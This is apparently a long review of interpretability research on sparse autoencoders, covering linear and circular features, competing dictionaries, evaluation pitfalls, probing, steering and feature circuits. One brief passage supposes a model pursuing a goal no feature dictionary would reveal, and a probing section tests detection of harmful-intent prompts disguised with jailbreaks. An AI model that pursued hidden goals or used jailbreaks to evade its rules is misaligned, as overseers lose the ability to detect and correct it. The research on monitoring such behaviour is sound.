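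His case against strong linearity draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without explicitly representing it. A chess-playing network may well represent the board in its activations, but it still has to choose a move from that internal board, which is the same problem as choosing one from the real board. At some point, a mechanism has to produce the move without a further representation to guide it. The knowledge of how a knight moves could be spread over many circuits that together produce legal moves, with no direction representing the rule itself. Similarly, if AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, prefers a move because of a long search, its final choice is explicit, but the reasons for it may not be represented anywhere in the system.

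This argument weakens estimates of how many features remain undiscovered, such as Olah's. Claude knows about small coffee shops, but that implies a direction for each one only if models store all their knowledge as directions. The argument also matters for safety. Many animals behave as if trying to maximize their reproductive success, though they have no internal representation of that goal. If a model pursued a goal in this way, even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't contain that goal.

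AlphaZero is only a partial analogy, because its search is a separate procedure built around a neural network. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. One commenter argued that we should expect directions because wherever a network has to make a decision, some direction runs perpendicular to the boundary between the options. That applies to the results of decisions, but Smith's argument was about how the network reaches them. He accepted that directions may be enough for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but they fall short when someone needs a guarantee that nothing is missing.

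Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. When commenters asked what would count as evidence against it, he said a structure that clearly served an algorithm but did not fit the model of independent, one-dimensional features. He thought a paper from May 2024 had already found one.

### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) allows a feature to be a vector of several numbers. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A location is reducible if its latitude and longitude vary independently. A dog's breed is also reducible if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A position on a circle is irreducible because its two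 coordinates depend on each other, since their squares always add up to the same number, and both are active at almost every position.

The sparsest description of a circle uses many latents, each covering a short stretch of it. Because these latents point in similar directions, Engels and colleagues grouped latents by similarity and reconstructed the activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

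A network can have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as expected from guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar prompts about months, GPT-2 got 10 right, Mistral 7B got 125 and Llama 3 8B got 143.

To test whether the two larger models used their circles, Engels and colleagues found the plane where the activations for the starting day formed a circle. They moved an activation to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the results implied that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. The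 phrase "very late on Monday" produced an activation shifted towards Tuesday. These results are strong evidence that the circle is part of the computation. A dictionary with one latent for each day can list the seven positions, but none of its latents represents the angle.

The result refutes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but it is consistent with most of the linear hypothesis, including the part that Olah considered essential. A circle lies in a plane, and a network can add planes together just as it adds directions. Engels and colleagues agreed that their features are linear in this sense. They found few interpretable examples, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

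Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from June 2024, argues that researchers found circles first because circles are easy to plot and were already familiar from small networks. It also describes a problem that even perfect SAEs would leave unsolved. Someone could list every feature in a layer, describe each one perfectly, and then build a new activation space by giving the features random, nearly perpendicular directions. The list would still be correct, but the days of the week would no longer lie in order on a circle, and later layers could not use the angle. The superposition hypothesis treats overlaps between directions as a side effect of having more features than dimensions, but here the overlaps carry information. Copying the directions from the SAE's decoder would restore the circle without explaining it, just as copying a network's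 weights doesn't explain the network.

Later work suggests that neural networks contain other multidimensional features besides circles. In 2026, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported that SAE latents typically cover overlapping regions of curved shapes. For example, one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat lay towards opposite ends of a single temperature curve. Goodfire recovered such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping latents according to when they were active together. Using a method that looks for subspaces instead of directions, the company also found that most concepts in the vision models it studied were multidimensional.

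These results make single latents less plausible as units of computation, but they also show a dictionary can contain the pieces of a larger structure. How much a dictionary reveals depends partly on the SAE's design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that SAEs tend to detect concepts that fit their built-in assumptions and miss others.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

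Even when every feature is a single number, there may be more than one way to divide activations into features. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a network that represents red and blue squares and circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can learn either the two colours and two shapes or the four combinations. It will learn the combinations, because they need only one active latent per object. Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, describing them would take nine combinations but only six separate features. In either case, the sparser description may not be the one the network uses.

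One reader thought this mattered little, because it is useful to learn that a model represents a red square even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately. The essay's reply was that one could defend individual neurons in the same way, since they describe the activations perfectly and every feature of the model is some combination of them. On this view, the difficulty is finding the combinations the model uses.

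Bushnaq, in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page that collects his posts, argued that there may be no single right dictionary to find. In a post from the first months of 2025, he separated three assumptions about features. If h is the activation, fᵢ the direction of feature i and cᵢ its strength, they are:

- Each feature is a single number, cᵢ.
- A projection approximately recovers it, so that cᵢ ≈ fᵢ · h.
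- The activation is the sum of all the features, h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

People often think the third assumption follows from the other two. In 2023 the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, said that features, viewed as vectors, form "an overcomplete linear basis for the activations", meaning that there are more feature directions than dimensions. Garg and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between linear storage and linear access. Bushnaq guessed that the second assumption was mostly right and the other two wrong.

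His counterexample is a language model with 1,000 animal features in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. The directions for fifty attributes, such as furriness and size, span the same subspace, so each animal's direction is a mixture of attribute directions. Some circuits use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attribute directions. One of these might use furriness to predict that an animal in the room could cause problems for people with allergies, and another might use size when the text is about houses or economies.

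Two attributes are enough to illustrate the problem. Let size have the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.6, 0.8). When a bear is present, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto the three directions gives a strength of 0.6 for size, 0.8 for furriness and 1 for "bear". The animal alone rebuilds the activation, and so do the attributes:

1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8)

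A dictionary that includes all three features at these strengths gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice too large. Halving every strength corrects the total, but "bear" then has a strength of only 0.5, while a circuit that reads the bear direction still receives 1. The other 0.5 comes from the attributes (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8). A diagram based on this dictionary would therefore make a simple circuit for bears seem to depend also on size and furriness.

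With 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, the number of links in the diagram depends heavily on the dictionary:

| What the circuit reads | Animal dictionary | Attribute dictionary | Both, at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal | 1 link | 50 links | 51 links |
| One attribute | 1,000 links | 1 link | 1,001 links |

Only a few animal features are active on any one input, so most of the 1,000 links are inactive, but different links matter on different inputs. Neither dictionary makes both kinds of circuit look simple.

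The circuits themselves can still read any of the 1,050 features with modest error, as long as few are active at once. An animal's direction typically has a coefficient of about 1/√50, or 0.14, on each attribute, and the directions of two unrelated animals overlap by about the same amount, so "elephant" is no closer to "pink" than to "parrot".

A reader, chanind, objected that the elephants in this model are only bundles of attributes. The model can't represent an elephant apart from its usual attributes, so it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both were tiny, pink and furry and had no trunk. On this view, the attributes are the real units, and a dictionary should contain only them. Bushnaq answered that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the directions for "tiny" and "elephant", with an interference of about 0.14. It can't add arbitrarily many attributes, but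 neither could a model with random directions in so few dimensions. He was willing to call the attributes the base units, but argued that some circuits would still read whole animals. A diagram of attributes would hide those circuits, just as a diagram of neurons hides most of what a network does.

Another reader, Adam Newgas, asked what would happen if further training taught the model which animals have high-scoring names in Scrabble. New circuits would detect the elephant's old attributes plus a high score, while the old circuits would still detect only the attributes, so the two would not share a representation of an elephant. Bushnaq agreed that a good tool should show two related but distinct variables in this case. He pointed out that directions can also shift during training in models where animals aren't bundles of attributes.

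He then suggested a version that avoids the objection. The 1,000 animals occupy 100 dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has its own random direction, which acts as a label. He thought the same problem would arise, but hadn't checked. The critics' position is stronger than he allowed, because a dictionary of attributes and labels can rebuild every activation without counting anything twice. If circuits read only the labels, that dictionary would also make them look simple. But circuits that read the whole direction would have some advantage, because interference from an unrelated animal would be about 1/√100, or 0.10, of the signal, compared with 0.14 for the label alone.

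The counterexample shows that the third assumption doesn't follow from the first two, but it isn't evidence that the assumption fails in real models. Bushnaq expected such cases to be very common, reasoning that language models seem to consist of many circuits and that there is little reason for these to share one set of directions.

### Finding the circuits first

The double counting arises because the entries of a dictionary have to add up to the activation. Bushnaq proposed decomposing the computation instead of the activation. Researchers would divide the weights, or the step from one layer to the next, into simple circuits, and then infer the features from the directions each circuit reads from and writes to.

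In the animal example, suppose one circuit reads the elephant direction f and writes along u, and another reads the furriness direction g and writes along v. Together they add

(f · h)u + (g · h)v

to the next activation. The two terms come from different pieces of the weights, so it is right to count both, even though f partly overlaps with g. Looking at what each piece reads reveals the elephant feature and the furriness feature. It doesn't matter that no dictionary could list both at their true strengths.

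Smith had also suggested that circuits might be the primary objects, and features sometimes only a by-product of their computation. Knowing that a network has a direction for Arabic doesn't explain how it recognizes Arabic. One circuit might check only for letters of the Arabic alphabet and another might respond to grammar, and both could write along the same direction. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, a forum essay about SAEs, makes the related argument that true features should be a property of the weights and recognizable without the full dataset. The giraffe latent in the animal drawer would fail this test, because nothing in the weights of the later layers is specific to giraffes.

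*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* considers two other remedies. Researchers could guess in advance how a model organizes its features and design a dictionary to match, but that organization is what they hoped to learn from the dictionary. They could also use information from several layers at once, for example with a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input. A reader pointed out, and the writers agreed, that this isn't always enough. If the data lies on a curve and a layer only rotates it, a transcoder can learn a separate latent for each stretch of the curve, even though the layer applies the same rotation to all of them.

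Working with weights is difficult because there are so many of them. A residual stream with 10,000 dimensions has 10,000 activations at each position, while a single square matrix that acts on it has 100 million weights. The essay gives this as a good reason why most researchers had studied activations, but it describes a direct decomposition of the weights as possible in principle. Apollo Research was already attempting one.

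## Testing sparse autoencoders, 2024 to 2026

While critics argued over what SAEs could find in principle, other researchers tested whether SAEs preserve what the model computes, whether their latents reflect the network, and whether those latents are useful. A bad result for an SAE doesn't always count against linear features, and some of the tests turned out to be poor measures of what researchers cared about.

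### How much of the model an SAE preserves

To see what a reconstruction leaves out, researchers put it back into the model. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's version, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. Many papers report the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the loss of the unchanged model, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE inserted, and L_zero is its loss with the layer's activations set to zero.

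Suppose these losses are 2, 3 and 13. The score is 10/11, or 91%, even though the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token has fallen from 14% to 5%. The score is high because setting the whole residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In this example, the zeroed model does worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8.

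Gao and colleagues proposed a measure called pretraining compute recovered, the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Their GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on loss recovered but only about 10% on this measure. The scores differ so much because loss falls slowly late in training. On the scale of the example above, a loss recovered score of 98.2% would leave the loss just 0.2 too high, but lowering it by that much might take ten times the compute.

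The compute measure also has drawbacks. It requires a curve of loss against compute, which outside researchers often lack. It also has to be read together with L0, because a dictionary made of the layer's own coordinates would score 100% while explaining nothing. The 10% figure is for one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through several layers requires inserting several SAEs, and the damage may accumulate.

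A larger dictionary might not fix this. When Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, the fit was much better with a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 128 active latents, this term is about 18% of the variance in the activations. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, such as noise that no dictionary can compress. Losing noise would be little evidence for or against linear features, but if the model computes with the missing part, that would be evidence against the strong version of the linear hypothesis. The measurement can't distinguish these cases, so it counts against the SAEs as replacements for GPT-4's activations but doesn't settle whether the model's features are linear.

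### Interpretability scores and random controls

Results from Bricken and colleagues' scrambled one-layer model and the later forum test on Pythia-70m had suggested that SAEs find little of interest in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions with their weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE and use that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent.

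In the smaller models, latents from random networks scored lower than those from trained networks, as in the earlier tests. In the larger models, the gap narrowed until the scores overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. An SAE therefore seems to need only consistent word vectors to produce latents with good explanations, and a random network preserves enough of the input to provide them.

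The latents of the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one token or a few. An explanation such as "the word 'bank'" is easy to write and confirm, so it earns a high score. A high average score is therefore not good evidence that an SAE has found learned computation. The experiment doesn't show that the latents of trained models are artefacts, and it has no bearing on whether models store concepts linearly.

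Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual average score can also mislead, because it gives a latent that is almost never active the same weight as one that is active all the time. An SAE can score well even if its most frequently active latents make no sense, so they tried weighting each latent by how often it is active.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the soft-frozen SAEs had an average interpretability score of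 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They did as well or better on a test of editing one fact without changing related ones, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan but leaving the language spoken there the same.

The soft-frozen SAEs' latents can still learn a great deal about a concept. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The strictly frozen SAEs did clearly worse than ordinary SAEs on most tests. At the same sparsity, an ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance, while those with a frozen decoder or encoder explained 58% and 60%. On fact editing, the strictly frozen SAEs scored around 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary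 SAEs.

When researchers looked for the single latent that best detected a given concept, the ordinary SAE did no better at one sparsity level than the one with random decoder directions, with both reaching an accuracy of 0.70. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

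They also built artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, chosen from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of these recovered three of the 3,200. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

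This is strong evidence against using reconstruction as a sign that an SAE has found the right features. The activations were constructed so that the linear hypothesis was true of them, so the failure was entirely the SAEs'. The artificial space was probably more crowded than a real one. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every fourteen in the Gemma SAEs at a typical setting.

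### Agreement between dictionaries

If SAEs discover a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of them. They found similar disagreement across three language models, two datasets and several kinds of SAE. Top-k SAEs, which reconstruct activations better, were less consistent than those with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

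The overlap may be low because the model has no unique set of features, or because the set is so large that each SAE learns a different sample of the rarer ones. Only the first possibility would count against a fixed list of linear features. In either case, a single dictionary can't be treated as complete.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes can also yield different features. Besides feature splitting, researchers have found feature absorption, in which a broad latent remains but no longer activates on some of the cases it should cover, because narrower latents activate on them instead.

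Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to use few latents. Suppose a network stores "starts with a" along a direction p and "starts with ap" along a perpendicular direction c. The word "apple" has both features, so its activation contains p + c. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct p + c. If the SAE instead learns a latent along p + c, it can reconstruct the sum equally well with that latent alone. The "starts with a" latent then stays silent on "apple", so someone using it to find words that start with a would miss this one without any warning.

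Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured this in SAEs trained on gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a text into a single vector. They followed the best latent for the first letter "a" through dictionaries of different sizes and recorded how often it was active on inputs with four two-letter beginnings:

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
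|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases in place of the general "a" latent. Each pointed partly along the direction for "a" and partly along the direction for its own two letters. In the largest dictionary, the general latent again covered nearly all the "a" cases, and the two-letter latents no longer pointed partly along the "a" direction.

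The largest SAE could also use more latents per text (128, compared with 32 for the SAE with 2,048 latents), so these results don't show that bigger dictionaries cure the problem. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per text as the largest, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too tightly. On their account, the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are mixtures that share a common "San Francisco" component, and Templeton and colleagues' L1 penalty was too strong.

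Splitting and absorption therefore count against SAEs with badly chosen sparsity but not against linear features, since the example with p and c assumes both features are linear. However, nobody knows in advance how many features are active in a real model's activations, so an auditor can't just set the correct limit.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues set out to explain when SAEs should and should not agree. They assume that every activation is a sum of linear features, that only a limited number of these features are active on any input, and that the activation determines how strong each one is. They call these features atomic. Bushnaq doubted the first assumption, and the theory offers a way to test some of that assumption's consequences.

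From this they proved that if the atomic dictionary's features occur in a rich enough range of combinations and strengths, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active entries, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many on some inputs. They illustrated this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. Inventing one word for both, "sidewalktree", keeps the person's vocabulary smaller, but describing a tree in a forest then takes that word plus another that means "without the sidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks appear separately often enough, the ordinary words give shorter descriptions overall.

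Real SAEs are too small to contain every feature, so a second theorem deals with incomplete dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common. A good dictionary of size m recovers feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and the SAE should add rarer features while keeping the common ones. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about six times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises.

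The theory leads to predictions that contradict the common view that SAE latents are unstable. To test them, Peng and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Many latents in small SAEs should reappear in all larger ones. When the researchers compared the directions of latents, 73% of those in the 4,096-latent SAE for Gemini and 69% of those in the one for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. When they compared the inputs that activated the latents instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

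SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across five datasets, including one with only Wikipedia-based sources and one with none. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which activations vary most, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Similarity between the texts alone therefore can't easily explain why the SAEs agree.

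Finally, large SAEs should contain both broad features and their narrower versions. On labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the two largest dictionaries had the best average recovery at every level. Single SAEs also contained chains of increasingly specific latents, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. One latent in a smaller dictionary responded to "transform", the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers, and it corresponded to a mixture of separate latents in the largest dictionary.

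These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Peng and colleagues started from 4,096 latents, which should mostly represent common features, and found that more common latents were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, most of which represent rarer features. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs also found common features and missed rare ones. If this explanation is right, researchers can have some confidence in a dictionary's common latents and much less in the rest. But the studies also used different kinds of models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as an obvious place to test the theory next.

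The study is the best evidence so far that SAEs converge on something stable, and it supports both SAEs with suitable sparsity and the idea that activations are sums of linear features. It offers much less support for the claim that latents are units of computation. An embedding is the final output of its model, so no later layer uses it, and the experiments can't show which directions a network's mechanisms use. Stability doesn't establish the claim either, since even the "giraffe" latent in Bushnaq's animal drawer example might persist across dictionary sizes and datasets.

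The theory can also account for the circles that Engels and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues showed that one-dimensional features can form curved shapes if their strengths are correlated, and recovered such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. A circle is therefore compatible with atomic features, but this doesn't show that a model calculates with those features instead of the angle.

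### Detecting concepts

Researchers who cannot check latents against a known set of true features can instead test whether the latents help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect something from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one statement follows from another.

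Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. The researchers expected these probes to have an advantage when training data was scarce, unbalanced, wrongly labelled or different from the test data, because a classifier built from meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit misleading patterns in the data. They compared the probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold.

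Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who picks the best method for each task using separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to that person's options raised the final score, as it should if the probes are ever worth using. This avo**ids** the unfair practice of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test. With plentiful, balanced data, the simulated person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on Gemma-2-9B fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement. For the other two difficulties, validation data would be unreliable, so the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

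SAEs with more active latents made better probes, but wider dictionaries made little difference. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work, warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a safety task, detecting whether a user wants to do something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts given to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on prompts from other sources, including some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules) that were absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts were made to look dangerous, such as ones asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

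An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training data, and a combination of about 20 that did fit it was distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction can use every latent at once, but it was still significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. The SAE therefore seems to have lost some of the relevant information.

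In both studies a direction in activation space performed best, so the results are much stronger evidence against SAEs than against linear features. Smith and colleagues left open why the SAE failed. The model may have a basic "harmful intent" feature that the SAE missed, or the probe may combine many smaller concepts, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. The distinction made little practical difference to them, and they stopped prioritising basic SAE research, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

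Sparse autoencoder latents had already helped to find a flaw in training data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in a bracket, which a probe could have learned by mistake. Even this advantage is modest, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such problems.

### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering as well as detection. Its concepts, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, came from published lists of SAE latents and their automatic labels. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. For steering, it had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score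 was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low, so an answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly scores zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
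| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

For detection, difference in means had the best average score. This method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. A linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied with it. For steering, prompting was clearly the best method. In prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, also steered far better than the SAE.

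Much of the SAE's poor detection score was due to its labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledged that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Picking latents this way didn't improve steering, however. The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both jobs and did reasonably well at each. This shows that a single direction can steer much better than SAE latents usually do, so the SAE's low steering score is weak evidence against linear features.

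Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They gave latents new labels from the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent received a label such as "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They then removed latents that had little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best latent-label pairs. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA on the benchmark but below prompting.

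Jørgensen and Hansen showed that an SAE dictionary contains some good controls for a person who has a way of finding them. This is a good reply to the claim that SAEs can't steer, but it doesn't overturn the original comparison by Wu and colleagues, which tested how well a latent works when someone picks a concept from the published list. Jørgensen and Hansen instead tested the best latents from a search that used labelled data and already favoured latents with strong effects.

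SAEs also look better when researchers train them for a narrow task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved and the information they pass on, mainly the two names and their order. Makelov and colleagues used this to compute a vector for each name and each order, then tested whether SAE latents could change those properties of a sentence as well as the vectors could. Some SAEs trained on sentences of this type could, and SAEs trained on general text also had interpretable latents for the task. The result favours both SAEs and linear features, but for a task that researchers already understood. The SAEs also tended to split what looked like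 a single concept into many latents.

Outside such controlled settings, steering is unreliable. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic effects, but success depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and they had trouble distinguishing latents for similar topics. They concluded that the method is not dependable enough for safety-critical uses.

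### Choosing latents by their effects

The gap between detection and steering suggests that researchers may be choosing latents the wrong way. They usually look for latents that are active when a behaviour occurs, then change those latents to influence it. In October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that evidence of a latent being active during a behaviour generally can't determine how changing the latent will affect that behaviour.

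Suppose, as a simplified case, that an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is zero on every natural prompt. One model's output is h₁ and another's is h₁ + 5h₂. The two models behave identically on natural prompts, so any score based on their activations and outputs there must be the same for both. But adding 1 to h₂ raises the second model's output by 5 and leaves the first's unchanged. The models' gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate, differ even on natural prompts.

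If H is the activation and F(H) the output, the estimated effect of a change Δ(H) is the average of

Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

over prompts, where ∇F(H) is the gradient. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes on SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When they ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases where anything changed. The probes were right in only 17% to 35%. They did worse than coin-flipping probably in part because they read only the last position in the text, so they predict no change for a latent that is active only earlier.

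In an example the researchers chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a standard discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

These findings are evidence against a common way of choosing latents, but not against SAEs or linear features. They give SAE users a better method, since sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probes. They also weaken the case for the older practice of inferring a latent's role in the network from its clear label.

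## From features to circuits: transcoders and the problem of faithfulness, 2024 to 2026

If a latent's label doesn't reveal its role in the network, researchers have to trace what activates it and what it affects. A circuit is a set of connected parts that produces some behaviour. From 2024, several groups built circuits out of learned latents, hoping to find a network's mechanisms while still using parts that people can label.

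### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used ordinary SAEs for the attention layers, MLP layers and residual stream of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. As in Templeton and colleagues' steering experiments, they split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the error ε(x). They treated both the latents in x̂ and the error term as parts of the model. Because x̂ and ε(x) add up to the exact activation, the model's output stays the same.

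To find the parts that matter for a task, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured the model's preference for "are" over "is". They wanted to know how this preference would change if a part took the value it has on the other prompt. Running the model separately for every part would take too long, so they estimated each change by multiplying the difference between the part's two values by the gradient of the preference with respect to that value, much as Guo and colleagues later did to choose latents. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values made the estimate more accurate. They kept the parts with large estimated effects and chose the links between them in a similar way.

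To score a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is an empty circuit, with every part at its average. In Pythia, about 100 parts accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma, the figures were about 500 and 50,000.

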